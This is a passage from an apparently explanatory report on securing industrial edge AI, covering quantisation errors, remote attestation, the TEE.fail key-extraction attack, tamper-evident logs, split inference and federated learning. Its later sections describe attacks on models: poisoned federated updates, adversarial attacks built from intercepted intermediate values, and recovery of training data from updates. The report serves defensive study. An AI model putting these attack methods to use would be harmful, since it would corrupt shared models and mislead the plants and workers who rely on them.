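Most plants should therefore encrypt stored models, close debugging ports and wipe devices before disposing of them, and leave masking to vendors whose models are valuable enough for an attacker to spend weeks in a laboratory copying them. Plants should also ask the vendor what happens after a theft. Oesch and colleagues point out that revoking a stolen device's access can cut off future updates and keys but can't take back weights that someone has already copied. The vendor could train a replacement model, but in the VeilNN tests retraining blocked only 30% to 44% of the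 attacks, depending on the attack's strength.

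## Proving which model a device ran and what it decided

The model on a device often differs slightly from the one its developers tested. They usually measure accuracy on a full-precision version in a data centre, then convert it to fit on a camera or gateway. Anyone who later investigates a decision has to establish which file the device held, whether it used that file, and whether anyone has changed the records since.

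### How rounding can silence an alarm

Quantisation replaces each number x in a model with a small integer q:

q = round(x / s) + z

The scale s is the size of one step, and z is the integer that stands for zero. The device converts a stored integer q back to an ordinary number by calculating s × (q − z). With eight bits, q can take 256 values.

Suppose an alarm sounds when a model's score is above 0.50, and the device stores the score with s = 0.01 and z = 0. The original model gives one reading a score of 0.503, so the alarm sounds. On the device, 0.503 / 0.01 is 50.3, which rounds to 50 and converts back to 0.50. That is not above 0.50, so the alarm stays silent. The same happens to every score between 0.50 and 0.505.

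The conversion software sets the step size during calibration, when it runs sample inputs through the model to find the range of numbers the steps must cover. A step of 0.01 covers a range of 2.55. If one unusual sample doubles that range, the step grows to 0.02, and scores up to 0.51 no longer trigger an alarm. A real conversion also rounds the weights and the intermediate results of many layers, so the errors can push a score in either direction.

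### Changed decisions behind a steady average

In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image models and a text model with four common conversion programs, then compared every decision with the original model's on 7,854 pictures and 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision reproduced every decision, but the eight-bit versions did not.

| Model | Conversion program | Decisions that changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
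|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, images | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50, images | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| DeiT tiny, images | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |
| DistilBERT, text | ExecuTorch | 0.26% | +0.05 |
| MobileNetV3, images | ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 |
| EfficientNet, images | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

In the first row, about 320 decisions changed. The conversion corrected 102 of the original model's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so average accuracy hardly changed. The other hundred or so decisions changed from one wrong answer to another. An ordinary accuracy test would catch the failures in the last two rows, but those two models are the ones meant for small devices, and every eight-bit conversion of them lost at least 2.57 points.

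Repeating a conversion may not give the same model. When Rane built the first row's model twice, with different sets of 256 calibration pictures, the two versions disagreed on 3.44% of the test pictures. Two files can share a version number and still differ, as with Siemens' partial updates, so the number alone is not enough to identify the model in a log.

When a conversion preserved accuracy, most of the decisions it changed were close calls for the original model. For example, the original model labelled one picture a golden retriever with a probability of 0.14, against 0.12 for a cocker spaniel, and a conversion reversed the order. This suggests testing conversions on close calls, which takes little computation. Before converting anything, Rane picked the 200 pictures with the narrowest gap between the top two answers, then checked whether any of those decisions changed. This caught all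 40 image conversions that altered at least 0.5% of decisions, with no false alarms on the exact conversions. The same check on 200 random pictures missed two.

A plant could save 200 such pictures from its own line and run them on each station after an update. The check would show that decisions had changed, but not whether the changes mattered. It flagged every eight-bit image model in the table, including the good ones. For the safety camera, a change from "person" to "no person" is far worse than the reverse, so the plant should count the two separately.

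These rates may not apply to a factory. Rane ran the models on PC and server hardware, and the image models chose among 1,000 labels. A camera that chooses between two answers should have fewer near-ties, and the text model, which also chooses between two, changed its answers much less often. But even a rate of 0.26% would change 260 verdicts a day if fifty inspection stations together checked 100,000 circuit boards daily.

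The pattern is well established. *A Tale of Two Models* (2022) describes it in models for edge devices, and *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) describes it in compressed language models. Compression can also expose deliberately hidden behaviour that tests of the original model would not reveal.

### The same file on different processors

Even a finished eight-bit file can give different answers on different machines. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one image model on several kinds of processor without changing the file or its scales. At full precision, every pair Shin compared agreed on all 1,000 test pictures. At eight bits, pairs that used the same low-level arithmetic routines still agreed on all 1,000, but pairs that used different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. Average accuracy again held steady. The processors all add up the integers exactly, but their routines rescale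 and round the totals differently.

Even processors on the same board can disagree. The main processor and graphics processor of a Jetson disagreed on 39 pictures, although the main processor agreed with a Raspberry Pi on every one. This is a problem for safety designs that use two different computers to check each other. At that rate, two cameras comparing 30 pictures a second would disagree more than once a second, though they should disagree less often if they choose between only two answers. Shin also tried restricting the scales to powers of two, which had worked for other researchers on a single graphics processor. This reduced the number of pictures on which a PC and the Raspberry Pi agreed from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on how the scales were rounded.

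More encouragingly, *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that eight-bit image models produced identical outputs on different Arm processors, which are common in small devices. Outputs differed only on the x86 processors found in most PCs. Shin did find differences between two Arm processors. The two studies' results may differ because they ran their models with different software.

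The worst failure in Shin's tests came from a Qualcomm chip that ignored the scales in the file. The model compiled and ran without an error message, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The same file scored 75.3% on a PC, so developers who tested it only there would have missed the problem. The compiler for a DEEPX chip rejected this type of file, which is inconvenient but much safer. A plant should therefore ask for results from tests that run the exact file it will receive on the type of device it will install.

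### Remote attestation step by step

The plant also needs to know that the tested file is the one in each cabinet. In remote attestation, a device's hardware signs a statement about which software it has loaded, and another computer checks the statement. The method relies on digests, which are short fingerprints that a hash function calculates from files. Changing one bit of a file gives a completely different digest, and there is no practical way to make a second file with the same digest.

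For the safety camera, the steps would be:

1. Measured start-up. Code in read-only memory calculates the digest of the next program before starting it, and stores the digest where that program can't alter it. Each program does the same for the next, up to the inference software and the model.
2. Fresh challenge. The checking computer sends the camera a random number that it has never used before.
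3. Signed report. The camera's protected hardware signs the digests and the random number together, with a key that should never leave it. An attacker can't replay last week's report, because it contains the wrong number.
4. Comparison. The checking computer verifies the signature and compares the digests with a list of approved values.
5. Release of a key. If everything matches, the checking computer sends the key that decrypts the model.

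*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out this general scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. In one of its use cases, dangerous equipment accepts commands only from devices with an acceptable report. The robot's controller could apply the same rule to "all clear" messages from the camera.

A manufacturer can also use them to protect its model from theft, possibly by its own customers. In that case the manufacturer runs the checking computer, and the plant may never see the results. A camera that restarts during an internet outage also can't get its key, so the robot stays slow until the link returns. Running the check on the plant's own network would avoid this, but the plant would then hold the key the manufacturer wanted to keep from it.

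The list of approved values must contain the digest of the converted file, because the original model's digest will never match. If the vendor gives each of fifty stations a different variant to limit the damage from a stolen copy, the list needs fifty entries.

### What an accepted report proves

| Question about the camera | Does an accepted report answer it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
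| Did it load the approved software and model? | Yes, for every part that the start-up sequence measured | An inventory that includes any separate AI chip |
| Is it still running them? | Only partly | Frequent reports, checks while running |
| Did it use that model for a particular decision? | No | A signed proof for that decision |
| Did the picture show what was really there? | No | A second sensor of a different kind |
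| Was the decision sound? | No | Tests on the device, comparison with what happened |
| Is the approved model free of backdoors? | No | Test inputs with known answers, checks on the supplier |

Whether a device can prove which model it ran depends on what measured the model. Oesch and colleagues point out that a digest from an untrusted application proves little, because malware can report the approved value. They also warn that measuring the main processor reveals nothing about an attached AI chip.

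A fresh signature can also cover an old measurement. A gateway that started in March can answer a new challenge in June with the digests from March. The random number in the challenge shows that the hardware signed the report in June, but not that the software in memory has stayed unchanged since March. Plants are especially exposed because they avoid restarting equipment. Birkholz and colleagues add that a device's state may change immediately after it produces a report, so even frequent checks can only shorten the time a change goes undetected.

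Some devices can't produce a trustworthy report. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) notes that many microcontrollers lack full hardware support for isolated software, and that managing keys is hard across a mixture of gateways and small sensors. A plant with such a mixture might start with the gateways that can change a machine's settings. It also has to decide what a device may do when nobody can verify it. If the plant switched off every camera whose report was late, a network fault would stop production.

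### Proof for a single decision

To tie a particular output to a particular model, the protected hardware has to supervise the inference itself. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the natural place to run the model, but small chips may have too little secure memory to hold it. On many small Arm chips, TrustZone-M divides the memory into a small secure part and an ordinary part, and ordinary software can enter the secure part only at fixed points. In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) used a board with 64 KB of secure working memory, but their modest image model needed 76 KB.

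One design leaves the model and the inference code in ordinary memory and uses a small program in the secure part of the device to guard them. The program compares their digests with stored values, locks that memory between runs, and blocks all other software while the inference code reads the sensor and runs the model. It then signs a proof that covers the code, the model, the output and a counter that prevents the proof from being reused. The program and its supporting code come to 1,523 lines, compared with 34,865 if the inference code were also in the secure part. The smaller codebase is less likely to contain a flaw that would compromise the device's keys.

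Supervising the run added only 0.83 milliseconds to an inference of 1,161 milliseconds. Signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds, which Kiri and colleagues leave out of their headline figure because any device that signs its results has that delay. A person approaching the robot would walk almost 1.9 m during the inference and another 37 cm during the signing. The chip also can't do other work while the model runs, so it can't share a fast control loop's work. Neither the delay nor the blocked chip would matter for monitoring a valve that wears out over months.

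The proof shows that the approved code read the sensor and that the approved model produced the output. It does not contain the picture, which protects the privacy of anyone in view, but an investigator can't use the proof to check whether a person was there. Someone who holds a photograph of an empty floor in front of the lens will get a valid proof of "no person". Kiri and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the chip, which are a realistic threat to a device on a wall or at an unattended site.

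### TEE.fail and the stolen signing key

All these proofs are worthless if someone copies the signing key. In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys from servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment cost under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. They built it from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

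The researchers' device, called an interposer, sits between a memory module and its socket and records the encrypted data that passes through. The processors they attacked encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted text. For each signature, the processor generates a secret number that it uses only once. It processes this number a few bits at a time, looking up a table entry for each group of bits. The researchers worked out what each entry looked like when encrypted, so they could see which one the processor fetched and learn that part of the number. Anyone who has the whole number can calculate the signing key from the finished signature, so the researchers needed to observe only one signature. They also needed control of the operating system, which they modified so that the relevant data would pass through the module they were watching.

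The server had all its security updates, and Intel's attestation system rated it as fully trusted. With the stolen key, the researchers could sign an acceptable report for software that had no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check for protected graphics processors with a report from a different computer.

No software update will fix this. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption on existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for better hardware isn't realistic as of 2026. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company plans no mitigation because its protection isn't meant to resist physical attacks. Intel takes the same position.

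The results cover server processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable line and the Xeon 6, and Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's Zen 5 server chips. A plant server with one of these processors could be vulnerable if an intruder can open it. The researchers did not test Arm TrustZone, separate security chips such as trusted platform modules (TPMs), or microcontrollers like the one on Kiri's board. TEE.fail therefore doesn't show whether most cameras and small gateways are safe. A microcontroller with all its memory on the chip has no memory module to tap, but it still gives off emissions.

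Attackers don't always need physical access to extract the secrets used for attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using only software.

If a plant accepts reports from any genuine processor from a manufacturer, an attacker can buy a used one, extract its key at home and impersonate a plant device. Birkholz and colleagues suggest trusting only the keys of devices that the organisation owns, so that the attacker has to extract a key from one of those.

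### A log that reveals tampering

Attestation concerns the software on a device, but an inquiry also needs a history of what the device decided. Each record in the safety camera's log would hold:

- the time
- the digest of the picture
- the digest of the model
- the output, such as "no person", with its score
- the action, such as "full speed".

The camera then links the records by calculating a digest for each one that also covers the digest before it:

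h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the digest after record i. Suppose that after an accident someone changes record 500 from "no person, full speed" to "person, slow down". This changes h(500), which changes h(501), and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who has kept the true value of h(600) can recalculate the chain and see that the new h(600) doesn't match.

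Without that independent value, the chain offers little protection against someone who controls the camera. They can edit record 500 and recalculate every later digest, leaving a consistent log. They can also delete everything after record 499. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs with a log of this type, explains that this works because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

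The camera should therefore sign a checkpoint containing the number of records and the latest digest at regular intervals, and send it to another machine. The other machine is needed because an intruder who controls the camera's software may be able to alter the log, get a new checkpoint signed for it, and delete the old one. Once the other machine has a checkpoint, any change to the records it covers will create a mismatch.

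The copy should also be out of reach of anyone who might want to change the log. If the management service stores both the logs and the checkpoints, someone with one stolen administrator account could alter both. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises the related problem that when the integrity of cloud logs depends on the provider, the provider may be a party to the dispute. If a plant and its camera vendor might blame each other for an accident, each should keep a copy of the checkpoints.

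### Records made since the last checkpoint

An intruder can still delete or rewrite anything recorded after the last checkpoint left the camera. At 30 decisions a second and one checkpoint a minute, that is up to 1,800 records. Sending a checkpoint every second reduces the number to 30. Each checkpoint takes roughly 100 bytes, so this would add less than 9 MB of traffic a day. But if the network fails for an hour, 108,000 records are exposed however often the camera signs a checkpoint.

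A camera can protect some of these records by authenticating each one with a secret key, then replacing the key and erasing the old one. Someone who breaks in later can't forge the earlier records because their keys are gone, but may still be able to delete the newest ones. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents a design that detects missing or forged entries even on a machine that the attacker controls. Detection doesn't restore lost records, though, and the attackers in Poland erased the firewall logs without trying to forge them. A plant therefore needs copies of the records elsewhere as well as the checkpoints.

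No chain can reveal an event that the device never recorded. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a program that approves software agents' actions gives no approval until the record is safely stored. Applying this rule to every command sent to the robot could be dangerous, because a full disk might delay a command to slow down. A better version would require the camera to store its record before sending "all clear", but let it send "slow down" at once and record it afterwards. The robot would then slow down if the log failed, as it already does when the link fails.

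The times in the log may also be wrong. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no clock of their own and can't rely on the one outside. An intruder who changes the camera's clock could make a decision appear to come before or after an accident. The chain preserves the order of the records, and the machine that receives a checkpoint can record when it arrived. Every record up to that checkpoint must have existed by then.

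### Reconstructing a decision and explaining it

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator runs the original picture through the same model and checks that the output matches the log. The plant therefore has to keep the picture, the model and the code that prepares the picture. The investigator can use the digests to confirm that these are the right files, but not to recreate them. The plant also needs a spare device of the same type. In Shin's tests, the Raspberry Pi and the PC disagreed on 42 of 1,000 pictures, so an investigator who replayed a decision on an office computer could wrongly conclude that someone had tampered with the log.

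Saving a few seconds of video around each alarm leaves a serious gap, because a camera that misses a person raises no alarm. A rolling store of the last ten minutes of video would take about 41 GB. The plant could preserve that video whenever the light curtain stops the arm or someone presses the emergency button, and could also keep pictures with scores close to the threshold. How long it keeps the video and pictures depends on the law, its workers' privacy and its disk space.

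Protection against model theft can obstruct an investigation. If the vendor releases the model's decryption key only to approved devices, the investigator can't run the model without help from the vendor, which may have sold the faulty model. A purchase contract should require the vendor to keep every version it has released and make each one available for replay.

Explaining the decision means finding out why the model gave that output. For the silent alarm, a replay would show a score of 0.50 on the device and 0.503 from the original model, so rounding explains why the alarm didn't sound. It doesn't explain why the original model's score was so close to 0.5. If the machine was about to fail, a good model might have given a score of 0.9, and rounding would have made no difference.

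Some models are easy to explain. The dairy's valve monitor largely reproduces a threshold rule, so an engineer can say that the vibration was below the limit. An image model with millions of weights is harder to explain, but an investigator can cover part of the picture and run the model again. If the output changes from "no person" to "person" when a reflective vest is covered, the vest contributed to the mistake. This test doesn't show how the model processed the vest or whether it will miss the next person who wears one.

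Even a narrow question about cause may have no simple answer. Rane tried to identify which type of calculation changed the decisions by returning one type at a time to full precision. Returning all of them repaired at least 95.7% of the changes in each image model, but returning any single type repaired no more than 61%.

A plant often doesn't need a full explanation before it acts. If a replay confirms that the approved model missed a clearly visible person, the plant can withdraw the model, keep the robot at reduced speed and search its stored pictures for similar misses. If the replay gives "person" where the log has "no person", and the spare device matches the original, the plant should look for tampering or a hardware fault before it concludes that the model was at fault.

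## Models split or trained across several devices

Replaying a decision is simplest when one device holds the whole model. Some systems split a model between a device and a server, or train one model at several sites without sharing the raw data. These systems transmit intermediate results or model updates instead, and an attacker may be able to read them, infer information from them or falsify them.

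### A camera that runs half a model

In split inference, a device computes the first layers of a model and sends the resulting numbers, called intermediate values, to a server that computes the rest:

answer = server part(device part(picture))

The safety camera could then use a model far too large for its own chip, but the robot would again depend on the network and the server. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) cites some privacy as a second benefit, because the server never receives the picture.

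Where the model is split affects how much data the camera sends. Suppose the first layer halves the picture's width and height and calculates 16 values for each remaining point. If the split comes right after that layer, the camera sends 9.2 MB at one byte per value, four times the size of the picture. If the split comes after a later layer that leaves 120 by 75 points with 64 values each, the camera sends 0.58 MB but has to compute more layers first.

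Splitting a model also provides only limited privacy. Early layers usually preserve much of a picture's layout, and *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper or a curious server operator can reconstruct the picture from the intermediate values.

A split model is also harder to investigate. The camera's attestation report covers only the layers that run on the camera, and replaying a decision requires the versions of both halves that ran at the time. If someone updated only the server's half, each half could match its approved digest even though nobody had tested the two together.

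### Fooling a split model by watching its traffic

The intermediate values can also help an attacker build an imitation of the model. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025) tested this on three common image models in *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning*. Their attacker couldn't read the weights of either half, but could submit pictures and intercept what the device sent to the server.

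The intercepted values arrive as one long list, so the attacker first has to work out how they were arranged in a grid. Values from neighbouring points tend to rise and fall together, and this pattern repeats at intervals that match the grid's width. With 512 intercepted lists, the method based on this pattern found the right width in every case tested. The attacker then trained an imitation model on 5,000 pictures to reproduce the real model's intermediate values and final answers, and used it to design small changes that would make the real model make mistakes.

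The table gives the attack's success rates against one of the models, ResNet56. In each case the attacker used up to 100 queries to the real system to refine the changes to a picture. The two columns show results under different limits on the total change, which would come to about 2 or 5 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly across the picture.

| What the imitation learned from | Smaller change | Larger change |
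|---|---|---|
| True labels of the pictures | 40% | 67% |
| The model's answers, with scores | 44% | 70% |
| True labels and intercepted values | 83% | 96% |
| The model's answers and intercepted values | 85% | 97% |

Interception therefore helped far more than seeing the model's scores during training. It also helped an attacker who made no queries during the attack, raising the success rate from 61% to 96% in one test.

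Rossolini and colleagues tested no defences and assumed that the attacker could get around any encryption on the link. Ordinary encryption would stop someone who only taps the cable, but not a customer of a split inference service, who legitimately handles the intermediate values and could use them to attack other customers. A factory that rents an inspection service may share it with such a customer.

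The experiments changed the pixels of small pictures of everyday objects and house numbers, so they are no better than the tests on copied models as a guide to the effect of printed patterns in a factory.

### Three factories, one model

Suppose three factories make circuit boards, and each has pictures of different defects. They want one model that recognises all the defects, but the pictures would show the others how they build their products. Federated learning lets them train it without exchanging pictures:

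1. A coordinator sends the current model to all three factories.
2. Each factory trains the model on its own pictures.
3. Each sends back an update, which lists how much every weight changed.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts the next round.

The usual average gives more influence to sites with more data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, give a formula that amounts to this for each weight:

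new weight = old weight + Σ (nᵢ / N) × uᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of pictures at factory i, N is the total for all factories, and uᵢ is the factory's update. Take a single weight that currently stands at 0.500:

| Factory | Pictures | Share | Update | Share × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.2 | +0.04 | +0.008 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | +0.02 | +0.006 |
| C | 5,000 | 0.5 | +0.03 | +0.015 |

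The last column adds up to +0.029, so the new weight is 0.529. If an intruder at factory A sends −0.40 instead of +0.04, A's contribution becomes −0.080, the total becomes −0.059, and the weight falls to 0.441. Although A is the smallest factory, this reverses the direction in which the other two were moving the model. The intruder could do even more damage by claiming that A has 20,000 pictures, which would raise its share to 71%. The coordinator can't count the pictures, because they never leave the factory.

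A coordinator could use the median, the middle of the three updates, instead of the average. The median of −0.40, +0.02 and +0.03 is +0.02, so the false update does little harm. But an honest update from factory A would have just as little effect if it differed because only A had seen a new defect. The median also fails if two of the three factories collude.

### Poisoned updates in steel and power-line inspection

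Real attackers would avoid an update as conspicuous as −0.40. In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried a subtler attack on models that classify steel defects, faults on power lines and surface textures. They trained a generator to produce images that look like one class but carry the label of another. The malicious sites then trained on these images and sent in the resulting updates.

The attackers controlled 8 of 20 sites. By the end of training, the shared model gave the targeted class the attackers' chosen label 84% of the time, averaged over the three datasets. Overall accuracy averaged 85%, compared with 94% without an attack. The abstract wrongly presents the 84% figure as the improvement over earlier attacks, which was 16 to 31 percentage points.

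Liu and colleagues also tested three defences, each on a different collection:

| Defence | How it works | Collection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Favours updates close to most of the others | Textures | 75% |
| RLR | Adjusts the size of the training step when updates look anomalous | Steel | 70% |
| FLAME | Groups similar updates, limits outliers and adds noise | Power lines | 56.5% |

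Because the collections differ, these figures don't show which defence is best. Some are also based on very few pictures, since 56.5% would be 13 out of 23.

The attack is easier to detect than the overall accuracy suggests. A factory that tested the shared model separately on each type of defect would see accuracy collapse on one of them. This test needs only the finished model and some reliably labelled pictures. The steel collection contains six kinds of defect but no sound steel, so the experiment shows the model misclassifying one defect as another, not classifying a defective sheet as sound.

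Chen and colleagues argue that many experiments exaggerate the danger by assuming an attacker controls a share of sites as large as 40%, and that 1% to 10% is more plausible. They calculate that if a coordinator picks 10 of 100 devices at random each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have at least four among those picked in 99% of rounds. When they tested known attacks under more realistic conditions, several lost their effect or visibly damaged the model.

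Their argument is about large fleets of phones and similar devices, and it gives little reassurance for three factories. Every factory would probably take part in every round, and a break-in at one would give the attacker a third of the sites. In *XFED*'s (2026) tests on non-industrial data, an attack did measurable damage with only 5% of participants and made the model nearly unusable with 20%. Of the defences tested, only FLTrust held up at every share. FLTrust compares each update with one that the coordinator computes from its own clean data, so the factories would have to give the coordinator some of the pictures they wanted to keep private.

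### Recovering a factory's data from its update

An honest factory risks revealing its data through the model update it sends. For example, a neuron in the model's first layer might multiply two sensor readings by two weights and add a constant. In a training step, the constant changes in proportion to an error signal, and each weight changes in proportion to the error signal times its reading. If the readings are 3 and 5 and the error signal is 0.2, the changes to the constant and the two weights are in the ratio 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.0. Anyone who sees the update can divide each weight's change by the constant's change to recover the readings.

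When an update combines several records, division gives a mix of their readings. Adding a second record with readings of 6 and 2 and an error signal of 0.1 brings the totals to 0.3, 1.2 and 1.2. Division then gives 4 and 4, which matches neither record. But an attacker can still search for the original records by guessing some, calculating the update they would produce, and adjusting the guesses until the calculated update matches the real one.

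*TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of search on models that forecast electricity use. The attacker was the coordinator, which followed the rules but tried to learn more than it should. It knew the model and the training settings, and had similar data of its own. Each record in the main dataset held one day of readings at 15-minute intervals, followed by the next day's readings, which the model had to predict.

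When an update came from a single record and a simple model, the coordinator recovered the first day with an error of about 0.2% and the second almost exactly. With four records at once and a model that is harder to invert, the errors were still only about 12% and 4%. If the records came from a factory, a competitor could use data this accurate to tell roughly when the factory's lines start and stop.

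The defences gave uneven protection. Adding noise to the updates raised the error of the best attack to about 22%, and sending only the direction of each change raised it to between 18% and 32%. Pruning, which removes part of the update, barely helped. Meijer and colleagues found that the most successful attack against noise was an older one trained on updates containing the same noise. When the forecasting model had a form of internal memory, attacks revealed the general trend but not the details of each day.

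A factory that trains on thousands of records before sending an update should reveal less than these tests suggest, though this isn't guaranteed. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that newer attacks can handle large batches and combine what leaks over many rounds.

### Hiding an update also hides a false one

Secure aggregation stops the coordinator from seeing any single update. In a simple version, each pair of factories agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B share the number 5, A and C share 2, and B and C share 4:

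- A sends 0.008 + 5 + 2 = 7.008
- B sends 0.006 − 5 + 4 = −0.994
- C sends 0.015 − 2 − 4 = −5.985

The three messages add up to 0.029, the correct total, but none reveals a factory's contribution. (Real systems use much larger random numbers.) Two factories that work together can still find the third's contribution by subtracting their own from the total, so the method protects a group of three less well than a group of thirty.

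If the intruder at factory A sends its false contribution of −0.080, the coordinator receives 6.920 instead of 7.008, both of which look random. The total comes out as −0.059, and the coordinator can't tell which factory caused the change. It also can't take a median or look for outliers, because it would need the separate updates.

Cryptographers can run such checks on hidden numbers, but this takes a lot of computation. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that adding protected data takes little computation, while comparing and sorting it take much more. An ordinary program can stop comparing two numbers at the first digit that differs, but a private one has to go through all the digits every time because its running time would otherwise reveal information about the numbers.

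One remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a participant show that a hidden number satisfies a rule without revealing the number. For example, each factory could prove that its update is below a certain size. This would exclude −0.40 but not necessarily a poisoned update of normal size. *ByzSFL* (2025) combines such proofs with two servers and reports a hundredfold speedup over earlier methods. The factories then have to run two servers, and presumably have to trust the operators not to combine the data they hold.

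Lesaignoux and colleagues use proofs against a different threat, a coordinator that cheats. In their system, the coordinator compares the direction of each update with the average, leaves out those that differ too much, and proves to everyone that it followed this rule. The proofs took minutes to produce and check at the scale they tested, and the model lost less than 4% of its accuracy on average under attack. But the coordinator still sees every update, so the system doesn't stop it from inspecting them to learn about the factories' data.

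Their design also keeps the factories from learning whose updates the coordinator rejected, so that an attacker can't use the rejections to work out what the coordinator will accept. An honest factory with unusual defects might therefore contribute for months without knowing that the coordinator is rejecting its updates. Because the basic method always splits the updates into two groups, it could exclude up to half of the honest sites when nobody is attacking. Lesaignoux and colleagues propose an extra check to prevent this.

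The coordinator could instead inspect the updates inside a trusted execution environment, where its own staff can't read them. This avoids most of the cryptography but may expose the factories to an attack like TEE.fail if the coordinator's staff can open the server.

For factories that belong to one company, the simplest approach is probably to let the coordinator see and keep the updates, and to guard the coordinator well. Competitors have more reason to hide their updates. They could test each new model on every type of defect before using it, which works even if the updates stay secret. They could also have each factory publish a commitment, a value that fixes its update without revealing it. If a test failed, an independent auditor could ask the factories to open their commitments and find the false update. The auditor could then attempt the data recovery the factories wanted to prevent,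 and every factory would have to store its old updates.

### Use in production plants

Federated learning has been used in electronics manufacturing. Siemens' *Federated learning in the industry* presents a "real-world implementation", and Siemens and Katulu's *How Siemens mastered Federated Learning with Katulu* (2023) describes its use in making circuit boards. The second document includes a chapter on where to get the technology, so it is partly a sales brochure.

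Training across company boundaries seems less advanced. In January 2026, companies and research institutes met in Munich for three days to build prototypes for sharing industrial data. According to ZEISS, one challenge was to train a model across organisations without disclosing sensitive data. For *Requirements for Using Federated Learning in Manufacturing Supply Chains*, Kallisch and Gómez found 21 peer-reviewed sources to review, covering uses such as predictive maintenance and quality control. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* (2026) notes that existing experiments don't fully represent the varied conditions in real chemical plants.

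The method can work at large scale outside industry. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports on language model training across three American nuclear security laboratories and fine-tuning across four government supercomputers. Few manufacturers have comparable computers or staff.

Defences for federated learning are further from practical use than federated learning itself. Chen and colleagues list 14 software platforms for federated learning, of which seven offer secure aggregation and only three offer a defence against poisoned updates. Two, IBM FL and Flower, offer both, though users may not be able to run them together. Split inference appears to be mostly a research subject at the industrial edge.

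Some obstacles have little to do with attackers. People interviewed for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) said faults are hard to trace after deployment because developers usually have limited access to another organisation's computers. One participant said the main difficulties in regulated industries were human ones, such as getting a model approved and monitoring it. Three factories sharing a model would have to agree on who approves each new version and who can withdraw it if it starts to miss defects at only one of them.

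## Supervising autonomous machines from a distance: the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Besides approving a model before it is used, people may also have to approve some machines' individual actions while they work. Onboard computers drive Waymo's driverless taxis, but they can request confirmation from remote staff in uncertain situations before proceeding. A truck in a mine or a robot in a warehouse could use the same arrangement. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to so many requests at once that Waymo's staff fell behind, and some cars stood in the road waiting for a response.

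The staffing problem is the same wherever a few people supervise many machines, although no attacker caused this incident and a plant has more control over its own floor than Waymo has over a city street.

### Dark traffic lights

A fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but may also request confirmation that it is safe to go. In a later filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, Waymo (2026) added that a car that has made a request waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes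 the staff who respond as answering the driving software's queries about particular situations.

The requests rose together because the power cut put the same unusual scene in front of every car in the area, and all the cars followed a protocol that favoured sending requests. At a January hearing, recorded in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer said the company had chosen this bias out of caution early in its deployment. It had worked in smaller power cuts.

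The city's account comes from emergency and transport records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines these records with Waymo's filing.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Some traffic lights go dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
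| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of Waymo cars than at any other time that day |

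Suspending the service stopped new rides, but it didn't remove the cars already on the street. The telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

### How many cars stopped

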